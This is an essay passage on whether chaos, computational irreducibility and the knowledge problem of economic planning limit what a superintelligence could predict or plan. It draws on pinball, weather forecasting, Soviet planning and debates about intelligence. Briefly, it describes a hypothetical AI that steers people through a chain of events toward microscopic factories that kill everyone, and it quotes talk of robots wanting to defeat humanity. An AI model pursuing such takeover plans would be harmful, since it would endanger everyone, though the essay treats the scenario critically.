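Where no such check exists, current models do noticeably worse. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports how six recent models performed on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task, although two did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by humans.

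This looks like the opposite of the 650 failed ideas, probably in large part because the work is checked differently. A Lean kernel rejects a bad first attempt, so the program has to try again. A weak paragraph in a research report produces no error message, so nothing forces a model biased toward its own writing to start over. The comparison isn't exact, since unreleased models produced several of the mathematical results, with far more computing power and sometimes with an expert at hand. Epoch's finding is still evidence against the idea that a machine able to invent in mathematics will be inventive everywhere.

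Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". Many practical questions can be tested, including whether a new medicine works. But the kernel can check a proof in minutes and recheck it after every change, while a trial of a medicine takes years and needs patients.

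## Pinball and weather: systems that cannot be predicted for long

In chess and mathematics, a long chain of steps can be as reliable as a short one, because each position or line of proof follows exactly from the one before. But predictions about physical things start from measurements, which are never exact. In a chaotic system, the measurement errors keep growing until the prediction is no better than a guess. Some writers conclude that even a superintelligence would hardly outperform people at tasks that depend on such predictions.

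### Twelve bounces

Jeffrey Heninger (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, calculated how soon this happens in a simplified game of pinball. Three round disks, each with a radius of 2 centimetres, stand at the corners of a triangle with gaps of 5 centimetres between them. The ball moves without friction and loses no speed when it hits a disk. The player wants to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

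Suppose two balls travel side by side towards a disk, a tiny distance d apart. The disk is curved, so they hit it at places where its surface faces in slightly different directions. If they hit almost head-on, those directions differ by an angle of d/R (in radians), where R is the radius of the disk. The bounce doubles this difference, so the balls leave at an angle of 2d/R to each other. By the time they have crossed the gap L to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

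L × 2d/R = 5 × 2d/2 = 5d.

The gap between two balls grows at least fivefold with each bounce, and by more if they hit the disk at a slant. After 12 bounces, the gap is at least 5¹² (about 244 million) times as wide. Two balls that started an atom's width apart (10⁻¹⁰ metres) are then at least 2.4 centimetres apart, so one may hit the next disk in the middle while the other misses it.

In general, if an error grows g times at each step, a prediction that starts with an error d stays useful until the error reaches some size D, which takes

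N = ln(D/d) / ln g

steps. Because of the logarithm, better measurements bring poor returns. Measuring the ball's position a thousand times more precisely adds ln 1000 / ln 5 ≈ 4.3 bounces, and the next thousandfold improvement adds only another 4.3.

| Error in the ball's starting position | Bounces before the error reaches 2.4 cm |
|---|---|
| A hair's width (10⁻⁴ m) | 3.4 |
| A thousandth of that (10⁻⁷ m) | 7.7 |
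| An atom's width (10⁻¹⁰ m) | 12 |
| A thousandth of an atom's width (10⁻¹³ m) | 16.3 |

Heninger thinks nobody could predict the ball's path past the third row, because of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle: the more exact an object's position is, the less exact its velocity can be. That limit seems too strict for a real pinball, since the effect is weaker for heavy objects and a steel ball weighs about 80 grams. At a speed of one metre a second, the principle would allow an error as small as 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, which gives about 22 bounces. But the ball and the disks consist of atoms, so at that scale they are neither smooth nor still. Twelve bounces is a fair practical estimate, and the argument would also hold with 22.

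Someone who places a pinball to within a hair's width can predict three bounces, and perfect instruments would allow about four times as many. Heninger accepts that a superintelligence might design such instruments. But with the same measurements as everyone else, it could only do the same geometry, so Heninger calls predicting the ball "not a problem that is solvable by applying more cognitive effort".

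### Why weather forecasts run out

Weather forecasters have the same difficulty with a much larger system. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the usual forecasting limit of about two weeks to a 1966 report by the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues. Charney's group extrapolated this limit from an early computer model of the atmosphere in which errors doubled every five days.

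Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist behind the phrase "butterfly effect", gave a deeper reason in 1969. In pinball, each thousandfold improvement buys the same number of extra bounces. Lorenz argued that the atmosphere is less generous, because small motions change faster than large ones. A mistake about a gust of wind spoils the forecast of that gust within a minute, while a mistake about a storm system takes days to matter. Errors also spread upwards, from small eddies to larger ones. In the standard theory of turbulence, each stage takes about 0.63 times as long as the next one up, where the eddies are twice the size. Suppose, for illustration, that the last stage takes five days. Then an error that starts in the tiniest eddies reaches the largest weather systems after about

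5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = 5 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days.

Measuring smaller and smaller eddies adds less and less time, and the total never passes 13.5 days.

Lorenz later acknowledged that this model left out important processes, and newer estimates are somewhat longer. Vonich and Hakim cite a study that found that starting data ten times more accurate than today's would make forecasts outside the tropics useful for about 15 days. Very detailed simulations suggest 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 within them. Forecasts have improved at a steady pace over the decades. Heninger and Johnson, in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), guess that this improvement took exponentially more computing power, because the problem gets exponentially harder with each extra day.

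### Forecasts that leave out the butterfly

Machine learning has since produced better forecasts with far less computation. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, and Pangu-Weather, from the Chinese company Huawei, learned from about 40 years of data instead of solving the equations of physics. The data came from ERA5, which combines past observations into a continuous record of the global atmosphere. GraphCast uses the recent state of the atmosphere to predict its state six hours later, then uses that prediction as the next starting point.

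Few experts expected this to work so well. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that forecasting from past data would require 10³⁰ years of records. That estimate was based on searching the records for a day almost identical to today, and the atmosphere almost never repeats itself that closely. Neural networks instead learn general patterns in how weather develops, and can apply what they learn from one region to another.

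Yet these models lack the butterfly effect. In a physics-based model, a tiny change to the starting conditions grows by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In the machine-learned models it grows slowly and steadily. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which leave out the smallest and fastest motions. They tested the idea on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them about seven times more accurately than a network given everything. The slow variables depend on the fast ones, but the first network learned the average effect of the fast ones without letting their errors into its forecasts.

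Pangu-Weather shows a similar pattern. The version that moves forward a day at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that moves forward an hour at a time does so for only 2.0 days and shows something like the butterfly effect. This may be partly because the hourly version takes 24 times as many steps, each of which can add an error.

This counts against a simple form of the detail claim. Leaving out most of the detail made the forecasts better, which few people would have predicted, so the method was both a shortcut and an unfamiliar solution. But models built this way do badly on extreme weather with no precedent in the record. The gains are also modest, as the logarithm would lead us to expect. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that its model can give an extra day of warning, which can save many lives. *WeatherNext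 3* describes a later system that forecasts better still, partly because it uses recent satellite images directly.

### Thirty days with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim seemed to find a much larger gain. They ran GraphCast from 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020, and compared each forecast with the weather that followed. They then calculated which small changes to the starting conditions would have reduced the error, made those changes, and repeated this, gradually including later days. The changes were no bigger than the usual errors in estimating the state of the atmosphere. They reduced the error ten days ahead by 86 per cent on average, and by at least 77 per cent in every case. For 61 of the dates, Vonich and Hakim continued with higher-precision arithmetic, and those forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and retained some skill until day 33.

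The method uses records of the very weather being predicted, so these were not forecasts in the ordinary sense. Similarly, a physicist with a film of twelve bounces could work out where a pinball had started to within an atom's width, but only after the twelve bounces. If the same adjustment worked every day, a forecaster could calculate it once from old data and apply it to tomorrow's forecast. Vonich and Hakim added the average adjustment to the starting conditions of every forecast, but this reduced the error by only 1 to 2 per cent, because most of each adjustment was specific to its date.

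The results might still show that the atmosphere is predictable for a month in principle, and that better measurements could one day reveal the right starting conditions. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) interprets them this way, arguing that the two-week limit applies to predicting everything at once and that some patterns stay predictable for longer.

The result was open to doubt from the beginning. When Vonich and Hakim put the adjusted conditions into Pangu-Weather, the error four days ahead fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast. Some of the adjustments had therefore been compensating for GraphCast's own faults. GraphCast also lacks the rapid growth of small errors that is supposed to cause the two-week limit. Vonich and Hakim suggested that small errors might affect large weather systems less than Lorenz thought, in which case leaving out that growth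 does little harm. They also pointed out that their forecasts had matched the real atmosphere, not just another run of the same model.

Their own follow-up weakens that argument. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), they left the starting conditions alone and instead made a separate small correction to GraphCast itself for each of 36 dates. This reduced the error over ten days by 76 per cent, almost as much as the 79 per cent achieved by adjusting the starting conditions. Using a new correction for every day of each forecast reduced it by 87 per cent. If such different changes all bring the forecast close to what happened, the match is weak evidence that any of them is right, because a model with enough adjustable numbers can fit one month of weather without becoming any better at predicting the next.

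They then accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. This reduced GraphCast's error by 31 per cent and Pangu-Weather's by 21 per cent. This result is probably a better guide to how much forecasts could gain from more accurate starting conditions, although the two models may share some faults. Vonich and Hakim now say they are uncertain whether the 30-day result shows that the limit is longer. The two-week limit is not a law of nature, but nobody has yet made a real forecast that stays accurate for much longer than that.

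### From limited prediction to limited intelligence

Heninger and Johnson argue from such cases that even a superintelligence with unlimited computing power would have little advantage over people at tasks people already do almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses, or at tasks no mind can do well, like predicting the twentieth bounce of a pinball. Chess lies between these extremes in difficulty, which is why computers could get so far ahead of us.

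*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) suggests that important parts of human behaviour may be hard to predict, because networks of neurons can behave chaotically, with errors growing large in less than a second. Even an almost perfect copy of someone's brain might therefore soon stop matching the original. If so, a superintelligence could not use the copy to find out exactly how the person would respond in a conversation. This is a good argument against the possibility of controlling one person exactly. It is a weaker argument against ordinary persuasion, because a shopkeeper who puts sweets beside the till doesn't need to know which neurons will fire. AI Impacts accepts that people are often predictable, and that some chaotic activity in the brain may have predictable averages.

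Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reviews two earlier arguments of this type, by Monica Anderson (2010) and Neil Lawrence (2016). Anderson and Lawrence argue that beyond some point extra intelligence brings little benefit, because the number of possibilities a planner must consider grows exponentially with how far ahead it looks. If each step could turn out in ten ways, for example, a planner with a thousand times more computing power could look only three steps further ahead.

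Sotala accepts that the limits are real but replies that people may be nowhere near them. Sotala cites a forecasting tournament about world events, in which the best participants, known as superforecasters, predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away. Some superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on it, so they had probably not examined vastly more possibilities. The reply is fair, at least for the kinds of questions asked in tournaments. A pinball expert could not triple the number of predictable bounces by thinking more carefully, so the superforecasters' lead evidently comes from regularities in world politics that most people miss. People also managed to land on the moon even though chaos limits human planning.

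### Simple rules without a shortcut

A system can be hard to predict even when someone knows its starting state exactly. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility. In *Can AI Solve Science?* he argues that the only way to find out what many systems will do is to work through every step.

One of Wolfram's examples, rule 30, generates successive rows of black and white cells. In each new row, a cell's colour depends only on its own previous colour and those of its two neighbours. If the first row has a single black cell, regular stripes form along the left edge of the pattern, but the middle looks random. The obvious way to find the colour of the middle cell in row one million is to calculate every row before it. Wolfram believes that no mind, however intelligent, can do much better in such cases. He bases this on a general principle he proposed, that almost all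 complicated processes are computations of equal sophistication, and not on a separate proof for each system.

Wolfram also holds that every irreducible system contains endlessly many "pockets" of reducibility, which are aspects that take little work to predict. The stripes in rule 30 are one pocket, and the slow, large-scale weather that GraphCast predicts looks like another. He thinks science consists largely of finding such pockets, and that AI can help. He trained a neural network with about 800,000 adjustable numbers on 32 million examples of a similar row of cells. It continued the simple parts of the patterns correctly but got the complicated parts only roughly right. The network was very small by current standards, so its failure is little evidence about a superintelligence.

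No one can skip the steps of an irreducible process, but a computer can do them quickly. An ordinary computer can work through a million rows of rule 30 in minutes, so its predictions would be very useful to someone colouring the cells by hand. No computer could represent every part of the atmosphere or a brain, so a planner dealing with these depends on pockets where shortcuts exist. Wolfram's argument therefore shows that AI will not answer every scientific question, but it doesn't show whether a particular goal, such as curing a disease, lies in one of these pockets.

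### Acting without a long forecast

A limit on prediction matters only to someone whose plan depends on the prediction. Professional pinball players, as Heninger points out, catch the ball on a flipper and then hit it up a ramp that scores many points and returns it to the flipper, instead of trying to calculate a long series of bounces. A roof likewise keeps people dry without a forecast. Such plans work wherever the goal can be reached by a predictable route, and a more intelligent planner should be better at finding one. They don't help if the goal is the prediction itself, such as the date of next winter's first snow.

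It also fails for any plan that needs a long series of exact predictions. AI Impacts describes a story people tell in which an AI says something to its user, who then speaks to the next person in a slightly different tone of voice. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends with microscopic factories able to kill everyone. AI Impacts rightly calls the story ridiculous, because the chain would pass through many chaotic systems that the AI could not predict. Chaos therefore rules out unfamiliar plans of this type, but not solutions like the air conditioner, which works without anyone knowing where each molecule of gas will go.

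People can also predict averages when they can't predict single events. An engineer doesn't know whether it will rain on a particular day in 2040, but can use rainfall records to decide how wide to make a drain. Forecasts for several weeks ahead work partly like this, since they usually concern whether a week will be warmer or wetter than normal. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), from the European weather centre ECMWF, announces experimental machine-learned forecasts of up to six weeks. According to MIT News' *Forget the 10-Day Forecast*, MIT researchers have built a tool that improves such forecasts by correcting systematic errors in existing models.

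Averages are enough for designing drains, pricing insurance or choosing which crops to plant, but a mayor can't use them to decide whether to evacuate a town three weeks from now. Heninger and Johnson add that the averages of some chaotic systems change unpredictably or depend on how the system started. If the climate changes, a drain designed using past averages may be too narrow.

A planner competing with a rival only has to do better than the rival. If one pinball player can predict three bounces and another can predict eight, the second should usually win, even though neither can predict beyond the eighth. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman doubt that this advantage would be large over long periods. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, judges and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and company heads, and infer that intelligence matters less in jobs with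 long time horizons. AI Impacts suggests more simply that company heads and politicians also need other qualities, such as charm, and that employers or voters may accept less intelligence to get them. It doubts that people with limited AI tools could compete with a superintelligence.

That seems right for most contests, but a rival can sometimes remove the advantage by acting at random. Someone who plays rock, paper, scissors by rolling a die will, on average, win as often as a superintelligent opponent. And many of the problems people hope a superintelligence will solve, such as drought, involve no rival.

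Feedback is the most powerful reply. Suppose a pinball player can nudge the ball after every bounce to keep it within a millimetre of a chosen path. The error grows about fivefold between nudges, so each nudge must correct the ball's position to within about 0.2 millimetres, or twice the width of a hair. The player could then keep the ball on course indefinitely, whereas a single launch accurate to an atom's width would keep it on course for only 12 bounces.

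Sensitivity to small changes even helps someone who can steer, because a weak push can have a large effect. In the 1980s NASA sent an old satellite past a comet, though it hadn't been built for that. The satellite had been orbiting near a point where the pulls of the Earth and the sun roughly balance, and small bursts from its thrusters there could greatly change its later path. Occasionally control doesn't require measurement. A pendulum standing upside down normally falls over, but it will stay up if a motor shakes its pivot up and down fast enough, whichever way it starts to lean.

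Nobody knows a trick like that for the atmosphere. People can influence the weather a little by seeding clouds, but AI Impacts notes that anyone who wanted to control it would have to adjust their actions daily as new errors grew. They would need instruments almost everywhere, enough different ways to push the air (what the cybernetician Ross Ashby called requisite variety), and enough energy for the pushes to have an effect. They could also never stop, because the weather would soon drift away from the plan. Steering by feedback makes long forecasts unnecessary, but it requires continual measurement and correction, the sort of work that, according to the detail claim, no intelligence can avoid.

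## Planning a national economy: too much detail for one planner

Keeping a country supplied with food, shoes and spare parts also takes continual measurement and correction. In most countries, millions of people share this work by buying and selling. In the Soviet Union, state planners tried to direct much of it from Moscow. Economists have argued for about a century over whether one planner could do it well, and they have developed the arguments for and against the detail claim more fully than anyone else.

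The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started the dispute in 1920 by arguing that planners would have no sensible way to compare costs. Without market prices for steel, cement and engineers' time, they could not tell whether a railway should go round a hill or through it. The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered in the 1930s that planners could set prices by trial and error, raising the price of anything that ran short and lowering the price of anything that piled up until supply matched demand.

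Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, thought the harder problem was knowledge. No single mind ever has all the relevant facts. If one did, finding the best use of a country's resources would be a matter of logic. One of Hayek's examples is the shipper who earns a living by filling steamers that would otherwise sail half empty, using knowledge that is local and soon out of date. Statistics can't convey this knowledge to a planner, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in place and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. National totals look steady from year to year only because people adjust every day, with one supplier stepping in when another fails to deliver.

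Hayek's best-known example is tin. Suppose a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for the metal. The price goes up, and people all over the world use less tin, switch to substitutes, and then to substitutes for the substitutes. Hardly any of them know what happened, and they don't need to, because the price replaces a great many facts about mines and factories. Nobody designed the price system, and Hayek thought that if somebody had, people would call it one of the greatest triumphs of the human mind. Someone still has to notice each local change, though, and the market divides that work among millions of people.

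Lange returned to the dispute in an essay published in 1967, two years after his death. He wrote that a computer could now solve the equations "in less than a second", while the market was an old-fashioned calculating device that worked slowly, overshot and might never settle. But he conceded that some economic processes may involve too many goods for any computer to handle, and that planners would then have to fall back on the market.

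### A thousand years for one plan

In the essay *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), the statistician Cosma Shalizi estimated how long it would take to calculate a plan for a national economy. The method is linear programming, which the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed for problems in industry. The planner gives each product a value and looks for the quantities that would give the highest total value with the available resources.

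Suppose a workshop has 100 metres of cloth and 40 hours of labour. A sheet takes 4 metres and one hour, and is worth 5 points. A towel takes 1 metre and one hour, and is worth 2 points. If s is the number of sheets and t the number of towels, the planner has to maximise

5s + 2t, where 4s + t ≤ 100 and s + t ≤ 40.

The best plan is 20 sheets and 20 towels, worth 140 points. With three more metres of cloth, the workshop could make one more sheet and one fewer towel, a gain of 3 points, so each extra metre is worth one point. Economists call this value the shadow price of cloth. The planner can use it to judge how scarce cloth is, just as a buyer can use the market price of tin to judge how scarce tin is.

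A national plan has n products and m limits on resources. The best methods with a guaranteed running time take a number of steps proportional to

(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε),

where ε is the error the planner will accept. If the number of limits grows along with the number of products, the time grows like n^3.5. A thousand times as many products then take

1000^3.5 ≈ 3.2 × 10¹⁰

times as long, or about 30 billion times.

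The economist Alec Nove estimated that the Soviet Union had 12 million distinct products in 1983, counting each type of ball bearing separately. In 2012 a good program could handle 12 million variables in a few minutes on a desktop computer, and Shalizi generously assumes one second. For a problem of that size, Lange seems to be right. But the plan also has to count coats in different places as different products, because a winter coat in Smolensk is of no use to somebody in Moscow until a lorry moves it. With a thousand places there are 12 billion variables, and the calculation takes about 30 billion seconds, or a thousand years. Food that spoils needs a date as well as a place, which makes the problem larger still.

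Accepting a rougher plan hardly helps, because the allowed error enters the formula for computing time only as a logarithm. Tolerating an error of one part in a thousand instead of one in a million only halves the time. Calculating just the prices and letting people trade at them doesn't help either, because every known method of finding the best prices is about as slow as finding the best plan.

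Splitting the problem up would make planning much faster. A thousand separate plans, one for each place, would take a thousand seconds in total. But separate plans would ignore the fact that the places share railways, power stations and workers. Shalizi points out that computers that each plan one part of the economy and know little about the others are very much like firms. If they adjust to each other through prices, they form a market.

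Fixed costs make planning harder. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs nearly as much with one passenger as with a hundred, so a planner can't find a good compromise by averaging a plan that includes the flight with one that doesn't. No general method solves such problems quickly. Fixed costs also undermine the theorems that markets give the best possible result, so they aren't by themselves a reason to prefer markets to planners.

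### Better arithmetic

Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, had already argued that computers could handle a whole economy. They consider a simpler calculation. Suppose an economy makes only electricity and steel. Each unit of steel takes half a unit of electricity to make, each unit of electricity uses up a fifth of a unit of steel, and people want 80 units of electricity and 20 of steel for other purposes. Total outputs E and S must then satisfy

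E = 80 + 0.5S and S = 20 + 0.2E.

A computer can start by guessing that E is 80 and S is 20. Putting these numbers into the right-hand sides gives 90 and 36. Repeating this with the new numbers gives 98 and 38, then 99 and 39.6, and the results soon settle at 100 and 40.

For an economy with 10 million products, Cottrell and Cockshott estimated these times on a supercomputer of the mid-1980s:

| Method | Time |
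|---|---|
| Exact solution, with every product a possible input to every other | 1.5 million years |
| Twenty rounds of approximation, with the same assumption | 3 years |
| Twenty rounds of approximation, with about 100 inputs for each product | 17 minutes |

The last step works because, in a real economy, making one product does not directly require most of the 10 million products. A loaf of bread needs flour, yeast, an oven and some other things, and a program can skip the zeros in the table of inputs for everything else. Together, the two improvements made the calculation about 50 billion times faster on the same machine.

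When readers cited this line of work against Shalizi's essay, he replied in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012) that it solves an easier problem. In the workshop, the planner had to work out that 20 sheets and 20 towels was the best choice. In the easier problem, those quantities are already chosen, and the computer only has to calculate that they take 100 metres of cloth and 40 hours. The easier problem also assumes only one way to make each thing. Shalizi's main criticism holds for the paper he discusses, Cockshott's *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*, because its target is given in advance and one industry makes each product. But he is slightly unfair to the paper, because its method does start from the available resources and shares them out to get as close as it can to the target.

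Still, faster computers and better algorithms could shorten Shalizi's thousand years. The mathematician Martin Grötschel noted that a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold speedup. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms about 43,000. Another speedup of that size would cut the thousand years to twelve minutes. Shalizi mentions theoretical results suggesting that the time must grow at least in proportion to the number of products. A method that reached this limit would need only a thousand seconds for 12 billion variables, so the results do not rule out one about 30 million times faster than the best guarantee. Nobody knows whether such a method exists, but searching for it takes only thought, which is where a superintelligence should have its greatest advantage.

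### Hard in theory, solved in practice

Some critics apply arguments like Shalizi's to intelligence in general. The writer Ramez Naam argued that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, a mind of intelligence 2 can design only one of intelligence √2, or about 1.4, so progress stops. Naam also used protein folding as an example of a problem that gets much harder with size. AlphaFold has since largely overcome that problem.

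*Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the essayist Gwern Branwen, disputes almost every step of this reasoning. Most hardness theorems concern the worst case, and the cases people meet in practice are often much easier. The classic example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. In theory it is hard in the same way as the wedding seating plan, yet people have solved it exactly for as many as 85,900 places. In 2007 they had a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.05 per cent longer than the shortest possible one. The simplex method, the oldest method for linear programming, is also very slow in the worst case but works well on real problems.

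Naam's calculation also assumes a fixed amount of computing, and a capable agent can get more. How much this helps depends on how quickly the solving time grows with the size of the problem, n. If the time grows like n^3.5, a computer a thousand times faster can handle a problem about seven times as large. If the time doubles with each item added, the same computer can handle only about ten more items.

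An agent can sometimes make a problem easier instead of solving it as it stands. A robot that sees badly can find its way around a warehouse if somebody paints lines on the floor. A planner could similarly simplify the calculations by ordering fewer kinds of coat, but then more people would have coats that don't fit.

Gwern's last point, that small advantages can have large effects, applies mainly to contests. The essay quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote that robots that wanted to defeat humanity would only need better rules of thumb than ours, not solutions to every hard problem. Similarly, a builder whose costs are 2 per cent lower than everyone else's may win every contract, but a planner who has to get enough insulin to every pharmacy is not competing with anyone.

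Given these replies, the amount of arithmetic is a weak reason to think that a national economy has too much detail for one planner. A superintelligence could quite likely calculate an excellent national plan, even if not the best one, if it had the numbers and knew what the plan was for.

### Gathering the facts

Cottrell and Cockshott's figure of 17 minutes excludes the time needed to collect data. They suggest that each workplace could record its inputs on a cheap computer connected to a national network. Experience suggests that getting usable data is most of the work. According to *Optimizing things in the USSR* (2016), a 1973 book on Soviet planning quotes a researcher who spent 90 per cent of his time cleaning data and 10 per cent on modelling.

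A computed planner did better than markets in a recent simulation, but it was given most of the information that Hayek said a planner would lack. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared the planner with simulated markets in 15 toy economies of 150 sectors each. A scoring program added up losses such as unmet demand and poor quality. The planner did best in every economy, with an average loss of about 0.10, against about 0.31 for the ordinary market. The paper itself lists reasons not to trust this result. The planner receives a complete table of what each sector needs from the others, the capacity of every sector, and an estimate of demand that is wrong by only about 3 per cent. In a typical simulated market, 41 per cent of sectors have no firm, and no firm can move into them.

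AI may make more of this knowledge available. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that computers can now record much that once stayed in people's heads, including skills people can't put into words. In the 1980s, the head office of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a system to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores by satellite from 1987, and its head office could soon see what each store was selling and decide what it should stock.

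Their model makes this more precise. Suppose a firm has N local managers, and its head office can keep track of K of them. Let λ be the factor by which central coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and α the share of that value the manager could get without the head office. If the managers' knowledge can be transferred, central control is more efficient whenever

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

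For a chain of 100 cafés with α = 0.2, a head office that can follow only 50 of them needs a λ above 2.4. If AI lets it follow all 100, a λ above 1.2 is enough. If the knowledge can't be transferred, the model supports Hayek's view that the local managers should be in charge.

Walmart's tills weaken Hayek's argument, because they record what sells in each shop, which is the kind of local fact that Hayek thought could not reach the centre. But they don't record what people looked for and couldn't find. Walmart also buys its goods at market prices, so other people have already done much of the work of finding out what is scarce. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that central control will remain difficult where situations are rare, people's tastes are unusual or a decision can't wait for a distant computer, though they expect such cases to become a smaller part of the economy. The economist Daron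 Acemoglu (2023) also thinks AI may have changed the terms of Hayek's argument.

A shipper looks for half-empty steamers because there is money in finding them, so the supply of such facts may depend on who is in charge. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes a model in which people learn less for themselves when AI gives them good advice. If the advice is accurate enough, and people readily cut back their efforts to learn, the general knowledge that everyone relies on eventually disappears. This is only a model, but it suggests that a planner can't rely on copying local knowledge once.

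People also lie to planners. A factory manager who admits to spare capacity gets a higher target next year. Shalizi sees no good mathematical cure for this. In one of Fernández Salguero's experiments, penalties made exaggeration unprofitable, but only because the auditor had a separate, fairly accurate estimate of what each person needed. A superintelligence might catch more liars than a human inspector, for example by comparing a factory's reported output with its electricity use, but somebody would have to install the electricity meters and keep them working.

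### Agreeing on the goal

The workshop's planner valued a sheet at 5 points and a towel at 2. If a towel had been worth 6 points, the best plan would have been 40 towels and no sheets. Somebody has to choose these values, and for a whole country there are billions of them. Kantorovich avoided choosing values by fixing the proportions in advance, say three nappies for every towel, but somebody then has to choose those proportions.

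Planning a firm is easier than planning an economy because a firm can aim for profit. Firms already do a great deal of planning. The economist Herbert Simon imagined a visitor from Mars who saw firms as green areas and the market trades between them as red lines, and who would therefore see mostly green. In his notes on *Planned Economies* (2021, last updated 2025), Shalizi sharply distinguishes planning within firms from planning a whole economy, for which he still names scale and the choice of goals as the two main obstacles.

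Citizens could vote on a summary of the plan, but officials would have to fill in the details, which also involve choices about who gets what. A dictator would have no more opinions than anyone else about details such as ball bearings, which Shalizi treats as a case of Ashby's law. The political scientist Henry Farrell gives a small example in Programmable Mutter's *AI has limits, even if many AI people can't see them*, while discussing a book by the computer scientist Ben Recht. A town can afford either a playground, which parents want, or a fire station, which would protect businesses. No optimisation method can choose between them until people agree on how much each is worth.

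A superintelligence could help more than Farrell's example implies. It might find a cheaper design that lets the town have both, or show that the old fire station is close enough. Shalizi describes a case where everyone has as much as they want of everything, so all the shadow prices fall to zero and the problem goes away. But if the parents and the shopkeepers know all the facts and still disagree, more intelligence doesn't make either side wrong. People also misjudge what they want until they have it, so a planner would need to hear from them again after the playground opened.

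### Finance, codes and ecosystems

In *Irreducible Detail*, on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson extends the argument from economies to the whole world. He accepts that scientists will keep finding new theories, but argues that some existing theories imply that no general theory will ever let us predict everything with little effort.

Finance is one of his examples. Anyone who could cheaply predict the price of particular shares would make a fortune, so few people can do it often, and the ability must usually cost more than it earns. Similarly, a codebreaker needs a lot of specific knowledge instead of one general trick, because there are so many possible codes and so many ways for one to be weak. Inventions are hard to foresee in detail because anyone who could easily foresee one would profit from it at once. Many details of an ecosystem fit each other, as a moth's long tongue fits a deep flower.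 Natural selection explains why they fit, but a biologist who hasn't seen the flower can't work out the length of the tongue.

Some of these examples limit a superintelligence more than others. One reader of the essay pointed out that some systems adapt to each new theory. If a formula predicts share prices, traders use it until it stops working. Share prices are therefore hard for current traders to predict, but a much better forecaster could profit for a while. Similarly, how hard a code is to break depends on who is trying. HAWK withstood human experts but not an AI. Ecosystems are a stronger example, because the length of the moth's tongue doesn't depend on the biologist's intelligence.

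### Is intelligence itself a mass of detail?

Hanson applies the idea to intelligence. He argues that human brains are clever mainly because they contain many powerful parts, each good at some things, and that software improves by adding such parts. Each new part is expensive. If so, there may be no general theory of intelligence that would let a small project suddenly overtake everyone else.

Large language models are a good test of this, and they support only half of it. Developers train them mainly to predict the next piece of text, and then to give good answers. This general method produced their abilities in translation, law and algebra, without developers writing a separate part for each. Alpöge used a general model, Claude, to find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Go programs changed in the same direction. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017),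 Yudkowsky points out that AlphaGo Zero surpassed the original AlphaGo with a simpler design and no human games to learn from.

But the simple method works only by taking in a huge amount of detail. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the computation used to train the leading models has grown four- or fivefold a year since 2010, which is at least a millionfold every ten years. They also cite evidence that language models have trouble learning facts that rarely appear in their training data. We would expect this if many facts don't follow from any others. Hanson therefore seems right that intelligence consists largely of detail that is hard to acquire, and that a small project probably couldn't do without it, but wrong to expect that people would have to build the parts one by one.

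Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet explains why a general method can work at all. François Chollet, an AI researcher, had argued that general intelligence does not exist, because a theorem shows that no method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky answers that nearly all of those possible problems are pure noise, whereas the real world is highly regular. His example is a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, a rule that goes back to the eighteenth century puts the chance of heads on the next toss at

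(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

For a coin that lands heads 73 per cent of the time, a program that always gives the chance of heads as 73 per cent is ideal. The general rule, which estimates the chance from past tosses, does almost as well after a couple of hundred tosses. It also works for a coin that lands heads 7 per cent of the time, for which the fixed program is useless. A person is more general still, because a person can notice patterns. If the tosses keep repeating heads, tails, tails, the rule's estimate gradually settles on one third, while a person soon predicts every toss.

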